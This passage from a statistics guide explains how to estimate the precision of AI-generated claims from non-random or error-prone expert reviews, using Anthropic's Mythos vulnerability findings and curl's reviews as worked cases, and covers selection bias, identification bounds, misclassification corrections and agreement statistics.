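The number of reviews per group less than doubles, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Arawjo cautions that the Bonferroni correction can be too strict when comparisons share items. For groups with separate random samples, it is barely stricter than necessary, since the exact allowance would be 0.51% per group.

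Researchers don't always make this correction, and it isn't always necessary. *AMLworld-Compact* presents 28 average results with 95% intervals and states that each interval applies individually. A reader interested in one particular model can use its interval as it is. But even if every interval had exactly 95% coverage, one or two of the 28 would miss the true value on average, so a reader who picks the most impressive result needs a wider interval.

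A team with a fixed target can avoid the correction by putting the groups in order before the review. It then tests each group in turn at the full 5% allowance and stops at the first failure. The chance of making any false statement is at most 5%, because the team can make one only if the first group in the order that truly falls short of the target passes its test. But an early failure prevents any statement about later groups, however good they are, so it makes sense to start with the groups most likely to pass.

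## What a non-random review can show

The intervals in the previous section require a random sample, but most expert reviews of AI output don't begin with one. Security firms start with the flaws that look most dangerous, and mathematicians read the proofs closest to their own work. The labels from such a review describe the claims the experts read. Applying them to the rest of the batch requires an assumption about how the unread claims compare with those.

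### How claims reach the experts

Without a draw, something else decides which claims the experts read, and it often has a predictable effect on the share they accept:

| What the experts read | Reviewed share compared with precision | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The most severe claims | Higher or lower | The AI system may have more evidence for severe claims, or may have exaggerated them |
| The claims that are easiest to check | Usually higher | A quick test has often removed most errors before the expert starts |
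| The most promising claims | Higher | Someone has already set the doubtful ones aside |
| Whatever the reviewer chooses | Higher or lower | Some reviewers look for useful results and others for mistakes |
| Claims that outsiders discuss in a public challenge | Lower, or higher if silence counts as correct | People are more likely to write about an error than to confirm a correct claim |

Software flaws show how strong the effect of easy checking can be. Some bugs make a program read or write memory that it shouldn't touch, and a tool called Address Sanitizer detects them automatically. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic concentrated on such bugs partly because they are easy to verify. All 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model reported in the Firefox browser turned out to be real. We can't infer from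 that record how often a model would be right about flaws in, say, the logic of a login page, where no comparable tool exists.

In a public challenge, which OpenAI's October release became in practice, silence about a manuscript may only mean that nobody has read it.

### The Anthropic vulnerability case

Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities combines several of these kinds of selection. Carlini and colleagues describe how Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that the company introduced in April 2026, works through a program. Many copies of the model each examine a different file, starting with those most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then reads each report and keeps only those that are both real and interesting. Anthropic triages the remaining findings and sends the most severe to outside professionals.

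Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had identified "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities". They acknowledged that they couldn't be certain of the severity, but offered evidence from 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors chose the same severity rating as the model in 89% of these reports, and were within one level in 98%. If the pattern held for the other findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

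Critics quickly objected to the extrapolation. Tom's Hardware complained in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* that the "thousands" came from only 198 reviews. The larger problems are that the reviewed reports came from a process that favored severe findings, and that agreement about severity is not the same as validity. If the 198 reports had been chosen at random, they would have been enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about 5 percentage points. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his coauthor David Lie pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model's unfiltered output contained false alarms.

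*Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), a May update on Anthropic's program to secure critical software, reports that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic multiplied 62.4% by 6,202 and concluded that the model was on track to have found "nearly 3,900" severe vulnerabilities. This assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed candidates would be confirmed at the same rate as the 1,752 reviewed ones.

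The May figures also cast doubt on the April extrapolation. Of the 1,587 valid findings that the model had rated high or critical, 493 turned out to be less severe. Exact agreement on severity was at most 69% among these findings, compared with 89% in the April reviews. The rate from the first 198 reports didn't hold for the next group, possibly because the reviewers or the mix of findings had changed.

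Severity ratings were even less accurate among published vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports an analysis by Echo, a software supply chain company, of 27 findings that had received public identifiers. The model had overstated severity in 13 and understated it in one. Only one of its eight critical ratings was upheld. In one case, the model described an attacker taking control of other users' workflows in the program Temporal Server. The maintainers rated the flaw as low severity because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The 27 are also a selected group, because only findings that had been reported and published could be included.

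Echo also doubted that the reviewed candidates were chosen at random, and suggested that their validity rate might show only how good the best candidates were. In June, Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and criticized the company for withholding details. Anthropic withholds them because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the flaws, but the company could still explain how it chooses findings for review.

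By November 2, when the list had grown to 37,966 candidates, the validity rate had reached 94.2% (6,009 of 6,376). Anthropic's count of valid findings includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the faulty code. The firms decide which findings count as valid, because maintainers don't see a report until later.

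Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without this outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. These findings make up 63% of all those it has reported, but they are not counted in the 94.2%, and according to the dashboard they may contain false positives.

Severe findings have priority for review, but Anthropic's page of definitions gives no rule for choosing among findings of the same severity, so outsiders cannot calculate a candidate's chance of being reviewed. According to the same page, Anthropic reduced three of its totals in November because many reported findings were duplicates. If the candidate list also contains duplicates, the number of distinct flaws is smaller than 37,966.

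### Two complete reviews by curl

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have reviewed every claimed vulnerability in two batches from Anthropic's models and tools. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a Mythos analysis of 178,000 lines of the project's code. The analysis listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers accepted one, at low severity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that new flaws are unusually hard to find in curl because it is among the most heavily audited programs in the world and had already been checked with other AI scanners.

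In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Precision was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct and 91% if any real bug does. Stenberg adds that curl has recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

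Anthropic's analysis had rated 44 of these 45 claims as low severity and one as medium, and the main program gives such findings low priority. The 91% suggests that less severe candidates can also be mostly real bugs, while the 11% suggests that maintainers may not regard many of them as security problems. But the claims come from one project and a service that may filter its output differently, so they can't represent Anthropic's 31,590 unreviewed candidates.

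### What the labels allow without assumptions

The labels do set limits on the precision of the whole batch, whatever the reason for the selection. Let f be the share of claims that the experts reviewed, p<sub>R</sub> the precision among those claims and p<sub>U</sub> the precision among the rest. The precision of the batch is then

p = f × p<sub>R</sub> + (1 − f) × p<sub>U</sub>.

Only p<sub>U</sub> is unknown, and it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to each extreme gives the identification bounds, the lowest and highest precision compatible with the labels:

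f × p<sub>R</sub> ≤ p ≤ f × p<sub>R</sub> + (1 − f).

For the November figures, the lower bound treats all 31,590 unreviewed candidates as false and the upper bound treats them all as valid:

- Lower bound: 6,009/37,966 = 15.8%.
- Upper bound: (6,009 + 31,590)/37,966 = 99.0%.

If the firms' verdicts are right, the precision must lie between these bounds. Unlike a confidence interval, they have no probability attached. The distance between them is always 1 − f, the unreviewed share, which is 83 percentage points here, so better verdicts on the reviewed claims wouldn't narrow the gap. Only reviewing more of the batch, or assuming something about the rest, can do that.

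The bounds on the number of severe vulnerabilities in May are also wide. Among the 6,202 candidates that the model had rated high or critical, the reviewers had confirmed 1,094 as severe and had 4,450 left to assess. The total could be anything from 1,094 to 5,544. If the 1,752 reviewed candidates had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would have run from roughly 3,750 to 3,990, a range of about 240 instead of 4,450. "Nearly 3,900" is therefore a good estimate under random selection and one possibility among thousands without it. (Both ranges leave out any severe flaws that the model had underrated.)

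The extremes are hard to believe, since it would be strange for firms to confirm 94% of the candidates they saw if none of the others were valid. The economist Charles Manski, who developed this kind of analysis, recommended starting with the bounds and then adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see how much each one changes the bounds. For example, assuming that the reviewed candidates are at least as likely to be valid as the others lowers the upper bound from 99.0% to 94.2% but leaves the lower bound at 15.8%. Raising the lower bound requires an assumption about how small a share of the unreviewed candidates could be valid.

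### How bad the rest would have to be

A tipping-point analysis calculates what would overturn a conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is that at least 80% of Anthropic's candidates are valid. That requires 30,373 valid candidates, and the firms have confirmed 6,009. The conclusion is false only if fewer than 24,364 (about 77%) of the remaining 31,590 are valid.

The statement would still hold if the validity rate were up to 17 percentage points lower among the unreviewed candidates than among the reviewed ones. The statement "at least 90% are valid" fails if fewer than 89% of the unreviewed candidates are valid, a drop of only about 5 points. The statement "at least half are valid" holds unless the rate among them falls below 41%.

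Outside evidence can help a reader judge whether a rate below 77% is plausible. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30% when it used Mythos and two other models on its own products, and that the rate fell as it gave the models more information about its environment. If 70% of Anthropic's unreviewed candidates were valid, precision across the batch would be 74%. But the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and, as Anthropic reports, considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Epoch AI also concluded from the public evidence that the model produces fewer false positives than its predecessors.

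Anthropic's candidate list may be worse than any of these, because it includes every distinct crash or hypothesis before triage. A crash is usually a real bug, while a hypothesis may be only a suspicious line of code. If the firms received mostly crashes and the remainder is mostly hypotheses, a validity rate below 77% would not be surprising. The public counts don't separate the two. The evidence therefore supports fairly well the claim that at least half are valid, but it doesn't settle whether at least 80% are.

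The same calculation applies to the severe vulnerabilities. The May total falls below 3,000 if fewer than 43% of the 4,450 unreviewed candidates are truly severe, compared with 62.4% of the reviewed ones. Agreement on severity dropped by at least 20 percentage points between the April and May reviews, so another drop of that size is plausible.

### What the rising validity rate means

The validity rate rose over time, but it should have fallen if the firms had been working through a fixed list from the best candidates to the worst. As of May 22, the firms had confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 candidates of all severities, or 90.8%, as Help Net Security reports. By November 2, the figure was 94.2%. If the counts are cumulative, the firms reviewed 4,476 more candidates in between and confirmed 4,283 of them, or 95.7%.

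This is some evidence against the worst fears about the remainder, but Anthropic added about 15,000 candidates to the list between the two dates, more than three times as many as the firms reviewed. All the later reviews could have come from the new candidates. The November figures also cover other Claude models, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Anthropic may have become better at choosing which findings to send out, or the firms may have changed their standards. Each of these could raise the validity rate without any change in the quality of the candidates that were waiting in May.

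A more informative comparison would show the validity rate, by month of review, for candidates found before May 22. A steady rate would suggest that the order of review was largely unrelated to validity. A decline would suggest that the better candidates were reviewed first, and its speed would give a rough idea of how much further the rate might fall. Even then, candidates that are never chosen for review could differ from all the reviewed ones.

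### How many random reviews 6,376 are worth

Meng's 2018 paper on voter surveys, which showed how 2.3 million answers could be no better than 400 random ones, rests on an exact formula for the error of any sample. For a batch of claims, it is

p<sub>R</sub> − p = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ,

where σ = √[p(1 − p)] is the standard deviation of correctness in the batch. The Greek letter ρ here is the correlation, across all the claims, between being reviewed and being correct.

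To derive the formula, let R be 1 for a reviewed claim and 0 for any other, and let y be 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. The share of reviewed claims that are correct is the batch average of R × y, divided by f, where f is the batch average of R. Subtracting p, the batch average of y, leaves the covariance of R and y, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, which are √[f(1 − f)] for R and σ for y. Dividing this product by f gives the formula.

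This derivation holds however the experts chose the claims. If they chose at random, ρ will be close to zero, typically about 1/√(N − 1) in size, or 0.005 for a batch of 37,966 claims. If they chose another way, ρ may not be close to zero.

Suppose the correlation in Anthropic's batch is 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible. The reviewed share f is 6,376/37,966, or 16.8%, so √[(1 − f)/f] is 2.23 and the error is 0.11σ. Solving for p gives a precision of 91.1%, about 3 points below the reported rate. A correlation of 0.05 is hard to notice because 94.2% of the reviewed candidates would be valid, compared with 90.4% of the others. If the correlation were −0.05, the precision would be 96.3%.

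Setting the squared error equal to the variance of a simple random sample gives the number of random reviews that would be equally accurate:

n<sub>eff</sub> ≈ [f/(1 − f)]/ρ².

With a correlation of 0.05, this is (6,376/31,590)/0.0025, or about 81. The firms' 6,376 reviews would then carry about as much information on the precision of the whole batch as 81 random ones. (They would still have done their main job of identifying 6,009 flaws to fix.)

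The formula depends on the share of candidates reviewed, not the number, so growth in the batch can cancel out the effect of extra reviews. With the same correlation, the 1,900 reviews in May were worth about 36 random ones. If Anthropic's models produced another 37,966 candidates and nobody reviewed them, the existing reviews would be worth about 37 random ones for the larger batch.

The formula can't correct the estimate, because calculating ρ would require labels for the unreviewed claims. It does show that a small amount of selection is enough to make chance error negligible by comparison. A random sample of 6,376 would give a half-point interval, but that interval applies here only if ρ is no larger than random sampling would produce.

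### Correcting for what the records show

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. Doctors usually order a biopsy to confirm a positive scan but not a negative one. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method to correct for the resulting verification bias.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan, and 200 of the scans are positive. Doctors biopsy all 200 of those patients and find disease in 160. They also biopsy 80 of the 800 patients with negative scans and find disease in 8. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 160 of 168 cases, or 95%. But if 10% of all 800 patients with negative scans have the disease, that group has 80 cases, and the scan detected only 160 of 240, or 67%. Begg and Greenes's method estimates the disease rate separately for each test result and applies it to everyone with that result, including those who had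 no biopsy.

For a batch of AI claims, the recorded feature could be a severity rating or a confidence level. The calculation is the same as for a stratified sample, but the experts chose which claims to review within each group, so the method assumes that their choices had the same effect as a random draw.

Anthropic's May figures allow a rough version. If the 1,752 reviewed candidates with high or critical ratings all belong to the 1,900 that the firms had reviewed, then the firms had also reviewed 148 candidates with lower ratings and confirmed 139 of them. (The split is approximate, because Anthropic assessed a few of the 1,752 itself.)

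| Model's severity rating | Candidates | Reviewed | Share reviewed | Valid among reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 6,202 | 1,752 | 28% | 90.6% |
| Medium or low | 16,817 | 148 | 0.9% | 93.9% |

Severe candidates were therefore about 32 times as likely to get a review. Applying each group's validity rate to all its candidates gives about 5,618 valid candidates in the upper row and 15,794 in the lower one, which together make up 93.0% of the batch. The uncorrected estimate was 90.8%, so putting severe candidates first seems to have made it slightly too low.

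Inverse-probability weighting gives the same result by estimating each claim's chance of review. A reviewed severe candidate gets a weight of 6,202/1,752, or 3.5, and a reviewed candidate with a lower rating gets 16,817/148, or 114. This is Horvitz-Thompson weighting with estimated chances instead of known ones. It becomes more useful when the records contain many features, such as the type of bug, the programming language and whether the model reproduced a crash. Dividing the batch by every combination of these would leave many groups with no reviews, so statisticians usually fit a model that predicts the chance of review from all the features.

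Both methods assume that, among claims with the same recorded features, the experts were as likely to review a correct claim as an incorrect one. They also require each kind of claim to have some chance of review, or they have nothing to extrapolate from. The first assumption would fail if the 148 candidates in the lower row reached the firms because they looked unusually convincing.

The labels can't reveal such a failure. Suppose only half of the 16,669 unreviewed candidates with lower ratings are valid. The batch's precision would then be about 61% instead of 93%, but the 1,900 verdicts would be the same. A confidence interval around the 93% would extend only about 3 points on either side and wouldn't account for this possibility. Adding more recorded features makes the assumption more believable, particularly if they include the ones that Anthropic used to choose candidates, but the reviewed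 claims still can't confirm it.

### A simulation with known answers

Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the problem clearly in their September 2026 experiment, which oversampled rejected chatbot responses. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated 68,371 responses from 1 to 100 and picked the ones they preferred. The preferred responses averaged 81.7 and the others 54.1. In the simulated review, a preferred response was only 0.54 times as likely to be selected for review as a rejected one.

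Despite that difference, the correlation between being selected and the rating was only about 0.03 in magnitude when the sample contained 5% of the responses. The averages imply that the sample mean was still about 4 points too low. Kawano and colleagues repeated the draw 100 times at each of several sample sizes and estimated satisfaction separately for 63 groups of responses. Larger samples didn't remove the bias, which was similar to that of a typical online survey panel whose members choose to take part.

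The simulation also shows when a correction would work. Selection depended only on whether the participant had preferred a response, so an analyst with a record of those preferences could remove the bias by weighting the responses correctly. Without that record, adjusting for scores from an AI judge would leave most of the bias, because those scores differed by only about 5 points between preferred and rejected responses, while the human ratings differed by about 28. Kawano and colleagues warn that prediction-powered inference, which combines such scores with human labels, doesn't solve the problem by itself.

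In a real review, the analyst rarely knows which of these situations applies. Security researchers may choose a candidate because the write-up is persuasive or because they know the software well, and neither reason is likely to appear in a database.

### Adding a small random sample

The remedy is to draw a random sample from the unreviewed claims and use it to estimate how many of them are correct. The existing reviews don't need to be random, because we use each one only to judge the claim it covers, as with reviews of the pilot claims in a two-stage sample.

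Suppose the security firms draw 300 of Anthropic's 31,590 unreviewed candidates at random and find 255 valid, or 85%. The estimate for the batch is (6,009 + 31,590 × 0.85)/37,966, or 86.6%. All the chance error comes from the new sample, and its standard error shrinks by the unreviewed share:

SE = 0.832 × √[0.85 × 0.15/300 × (1 − 300/31,590)] ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

The approximate 95% interval runs from 83% to 90%. The 6,376 existing reviews left a range of 83 percentage points, and 300 more would reduce it to about 7. The additional reviews would also support the claim that at least 80% of the candidates are valid, which the existing reviews couldn't do without an assumption about the unreviewed candidates.

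If the firms reviewed 300 candidates at random, most would probably be less severe than the ones they would otherwise have reviewed. The firms averaged about 27 reviews a day between May and November, so the sample would take them roughly 11 days, which could delay the repair of a dangerous flaw. Spreading the random reviews over several months would reduce the disruption.

The draw has to include the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, unless the firms have reviewed them since. Maintainers may have replied to some of these, but their replies aren't a random sample either. The firms also have to reach a verdict on every candidate in the draw, including those with confusing reports or no working demonstration, since these are probably the ones the usual process leaves unresolved.

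Stratifying the random sample by severity and bug type would allow a direct test of the corrections based on recorded features. If 94% of the reviewed low-severity candidates were valid but only 70% of a random sample of the unreviewed ones were, the assumption behind Begg and Greenes's method would have failed for that group. Similar rates would give some reason to trust the method, though a small sample could miss a modest difference.

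A one-time random sample becomes outdated as the models produce more candidates. Anthropic could avoid this by giving each candidate a 1% chance of mandatory review when it enters the list, before anyone has read it. The firms could still choose their other reviews by severity. With 37,966 candidates, this would have required about 380 random reviews over the life of the program, some of which the firms would have done anyway.

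## When reviewers make mistakes or disagree

A random sample prevents selection bias, but experts can still misjudge the claims in it. In the earlier example, security firms accepted 255 of 300 random candidates from Anthropic's list, or 85%. This matches the true share of valid candidates in the sample only if the firms made no mistakes, or if they wrongly accepted exactly as many candidates as they wrongly rejected.

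### The reviewer as an imperfect test

Reviewers can reject correct claims and accept incorrect ones, just as blood tests can miss infections and report infections that aren't there. Epidemiologists describe a test by how often it makes each kind of mistake, and the same approach works for reviewers. Reviewer sensitivity, s, is the chance that a reviewer accepts a correct claim. The false acceptance rate, α, is the chance that a reviewer accepts an incorrect one.

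Suppose 850 of 1,000 claims are correct, and a reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a false acceptance rate of 0.3. On average, the reviewer accepts 833 of the correct claims and 45 of the 150 incorrect ones, or 87.8% of the total. If θ is the precision (p in earlier sections), the acceptance rate q is

q = sθ + α(1 − θ).

Accepting incorrect claims raises the acceptance rate, and rejecting correct claims lowers it. Choi and colleagues write the resulting bias, q − θ, as α(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ, the share of claims wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. In a batch with 95% precision, a reviewer who accepts half the incorrect claims adds 2.5 percentage points to the acceptance rate. If the same reviewer also rejects 5% of the correct claims, the rate falls by 4.75 points to 92.75%, which is below the true precision even though the reviewer misses half the errors.

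To recover the precision from the acceptance rate, subtract α from both sides of the formula. This gives q − α = θ(s − α), so

θ = (q − α)/(s − α).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. If reviewers accept 90% of claims and have a sensitivity of 0.98, precision is 0.6/0.68, or about 88%, when α is 0.3. It is 0.4/0.48, or about 83%, when α is 0.5.

The error rates of the firms that review Anthropic's candidates are not public, but the formula shows how much they could affect the precision estimate. For any given α, the corrected precision is lowest when s is 1. If s is 1 and the firms accept 30% of false candidates, their 94.2% acceptance rate implies that 92% of the reviewed candidates are valid. If they accept half of false candidates, the figure is 88%.

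The formula also rules out some error rates. If reviewers are more likely to accept a correct claim than an incorrect one, the acceptance rate must lie between α and s. A team that observes 90% acceptance and assumes a sensitivity of 0.85 will calculate a precision above 100%. Either the assumed sensitivity is wrong for that batch or the sample's acceptance rate was unusually high by chance.

### Why a larger sample doesn't cure leniency

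In a batch with 83.3% precision, reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a false acceptance rate of 0.5 will accept about 90% of the claims. With 400 random reviews, the usual 95% interval is roughly 87% to 93%. With 10,000 reviews from a very large batch, it is 89.4% to 90.6%. Both intervals exclude the true precision, and the larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Correcting the estimate removes the bias but increases the uncertainty. Dividing by s − α also divides the standard error by that amount, so the uncertainty grows as reviewers become worse at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. If s equals α, the acceptance rate doesn't depend on the precision, so the reviews provide no information about precision.

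The error rates are usually estimates too. If s comes from m<sub>1</sub> claims known to be correct, α comes from m<sub>0</sub> claims known to be incorrect, and n is the number of ordinary reviews, the variance is approximately

Var(θ̂) ≈ [ q(1 − q)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m<sub>1</sub> + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/m<sub>0</sub> ] / (s − α)².

The table uses 400 reviews, a 90% acceptance rate and a sensitivity of 0.98. The last column assumes that the error rates were estimated from 100 correct and 50 incorrect claims.

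| False acceptance rate | Corrected precision | Standard error, error rates known (points) | Standard error, error rates estimated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 88% | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.7 | 71% | 5.4 | 9.2 |

Additional ordinary reviews shrink only the first term of the variance. When α is 0.5, an unlimited number of them would reduce the standard error only from 4.7 to 3.5 points. Beyond a certain point, experts should therefore spend their time measuring the error rates instead.

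A medical example shows how large this part of the uncertainty can be. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. A separate study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave 1 false positive among 32 uninfected women. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the separate study.

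With a standard error larger than the estimate, an ordinary interval would extend below zero. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen originally proposed performs poorly because it relies on a bell curve. Edwards and colleagues mention a bootstrap that resamples both the main data and the data behind the error rates. (The correction is equally unstable for AI judges that barely distinguish right from wrong, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).)

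Leniency also weakens the evidence from a review that finds no errors. If reviewers accept all 59 claims in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that they would accept at least 95% of all the claims. But if they accept half of all incorrect claims, we can be 95% confident only that precision is at least 90%. To support a precision of at least 95%, they would have to review 119 claims without rejecting any.

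### Measuring the error rates

The most direct way to estimate how often reviewers err is to mix claims already known to be correct or incorrect into the ordinary reviews. For mathematics, a team could plant theorems with machine-checked proofs, along with altered versions that leave out a necessary assumption. For software, it could plant reports of flaws that maintainers have confirmed, along with reports about code that an attacker can't reach. The share of correct planted claims that reviewers accept estimates s, and the share of incorrect planted claims that they accept estimates α.

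Reviewers must not be able to recognize the planted claims, and there must be enough planted claims to estimate α precisely. If reviewers accept 15 of 50 incorrect plants, the estimate of α is 30%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 18% to 45%. With 90% acceptance and a sensitivity of 0.98, the uncertainty in α alone means the corrected precision could be anywhere from 90% (if α is 18%) down to 85% (if α is 45%).

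A bigger problem is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. People can plant only the kinds of errors they think of, while real errors in an AI system's output have usually survived its own checks and may sit inside a fluent argument. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) found that an AI checker of clinical notes did worse on misplaced text in real notes than on planted errors. It found only 13% of the labeled cases in the real notes.

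If reviewers accept 10% of planted errors but 40% of real ones, a team that relies on the planted errors and observes 90% acceptance will estimate a precision of 91% when the true figure is 86%. Planting real errors from earlier batches helps only partly, because those are the errors someone caught, and they are probably easier to spot than the ones everyone missed.

In repeat review, the same expert or another one judges some claims again without seeing the first verdict, so no planted claims are needed. If a claim has one right answer and two verdicts on it differ, one of them is wrong. So if two reviewers disagree on 14% of claims, at least 7% of their verdicts are wrong. The real error rate could be much higher, because repeat review can't detect mistakes that experts make both times.

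The third method is to give a subsample a deeper review, for example by having specialists rederive a proof or build a working attack. Suppose experts quickly review a batch of 1,000 claims and accept 900. Specialists then examine 100 random accepted claims, of which 92 are correct, and 50 random rejected claims, of which 10 are correct. Scaling up gives this table:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
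|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the quick review | 828 | 72 | 900 |
| Rejected in the quick review | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

The estimated precision is 84.8%, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. Sensitivity is 828/848, or 98%, and the false acceptance rate is 72/152, or 47%. So the experts missed almost half the errors even though 92% of the claims they accepted were correct.

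The scaling matters because the specialists examined half of the rejected claims but only a ninth of the accepted ones. The experts had accepted only 8 of the 48 claims that the specialists found incorrect, so without scaling, α would appear to be 17%. Begg and Greenes's method corrects this verification bias, and *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) gives the formulas for sensitivity and specificity. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for records of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, makes the more general point that how a team draws its subsample determines which error rates it can estimate.

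Specialists should not see the first verdict. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti et al., 2026) cites a study of mammogram readers in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A specialist who knows that a colleague has accepted a proof may similarly be inclined to accept it. Specialists can also be wrong, in which case s and α measure agreement with them rather than with the truth.

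Whatever the method, the error rates have to apply to the batch being estimated. Reviewers who catch most arithmetic slips may miss most faulty definitions, so α depends on the mix of errors. If a new model stops making the obvious mistakes, α could rise without any change in the reviewers, and a correction based on last year's α would then overestimate precision.

### What agreement statistics measure

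Many studies report how often two reviewers agree, because this is easier to find out than how often they are right. Raw agreement is the share of claims that get the same verdict from both. Some agreement would occur even if the reviewers guessed, so chance-corrected statistics use

(A − C)/(1 − C),

where A is the raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

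Cohen's kappa calculates C as if each reviewer accepted claims at random at their usual rate. Gwet's AC1 uses C = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average acceptance rate of the two reviewers. The two statistics can give very different results for the same raw agreement. In these two examples of 100 claims, each reviewer is the one who accepts in half of the disagreements:

| | Nearly all claims accepted | Half of claims accepted |
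|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 88 | 45 |
| Both reject | 2 | 45 |
| Reviewers disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the first example, each reviewer accepts 93% of the claims. Two people accepting at random at that rate would agree on 0.93² + 0.07², or 87%, of the claims. Agreement could therefore exceed chance by at most 13 points, and the reviewers exceeded it by 3. If both reviewers always answer yes, kappa is undefined, because C is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of how language models choose clinical evidence, had two review records for each of 50 cases. On one question, the records agreed every time, and the study lists kappa as not available.

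Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it is why *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) uses AC1. But the low kappa in the first example reflects a real weakness. Of the 12 claims that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only 2, so they hardly agreed about which claims were wrong. AC1 does not show this because nearly all the agreement comes from claims that both accepted. The four underlying counts are more informative than either statistic.

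*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement of this kind. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct (kappa 0.28, AC1 0.82), but only 59.9% of the time on whether a correct criticism was significant.

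These figures imply that the scientists rated about 89% of the criticisms correct. When one scientist judged a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. So even with an AC1 that Kim and colleagues label "almost perfect", the scientists could often disagree about which criticisms were incorrect. This is a reason for some caution about the paper's main comparison. On average, the scientists judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three AI reviewers. That gap of 6 to 10 points is smaller than the 14% rate of disagreement, though averaging over many criticisms cancels some of the random mistakes.

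Reviewers disagree more in some other studies. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgment was used. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), experts checked possible defects in a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. They confirmed 91.2% of the defects that two AI passes had flagged without marking them as borderline, but only 27.6% of those on which the passes had merely agreed. A reviewer who sees mainly clear cases will therefore look more reliable than one who sees mainly doubtful ones.

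### Agreement without accuracy

Two reviewers can agree on most items and still be poor at finding errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which clinicians label 5 of 100 notes unsafe. A second judge passes all five and wrongly flags five others, but still agrees with the clinicians on 90 notes.

Even detailed agreement figures narrow down precision only slightly. Suppose that two equally skilled scientists produced the ratings in Kim and colleagues' study and that their mistakes were independent. Any precision from about 69% to 97% would then fit the figures. For example, 95% of the criticisms could be correct, with each scientist rejecting 84% of the incorrect ones and 7% of the correct ones. Or 80% could be correct, with each scientist rejecting 44% of the incorrect ones and 3% of the correct ones.

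With at least three reviewers, it becomes possible to estimate precision and the error rates together. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard model for this in 1979. Each claim has a hidden true status, and each reviewer has their own s and α. The chance that the first two reviewers accept a claim and the third rejects it is

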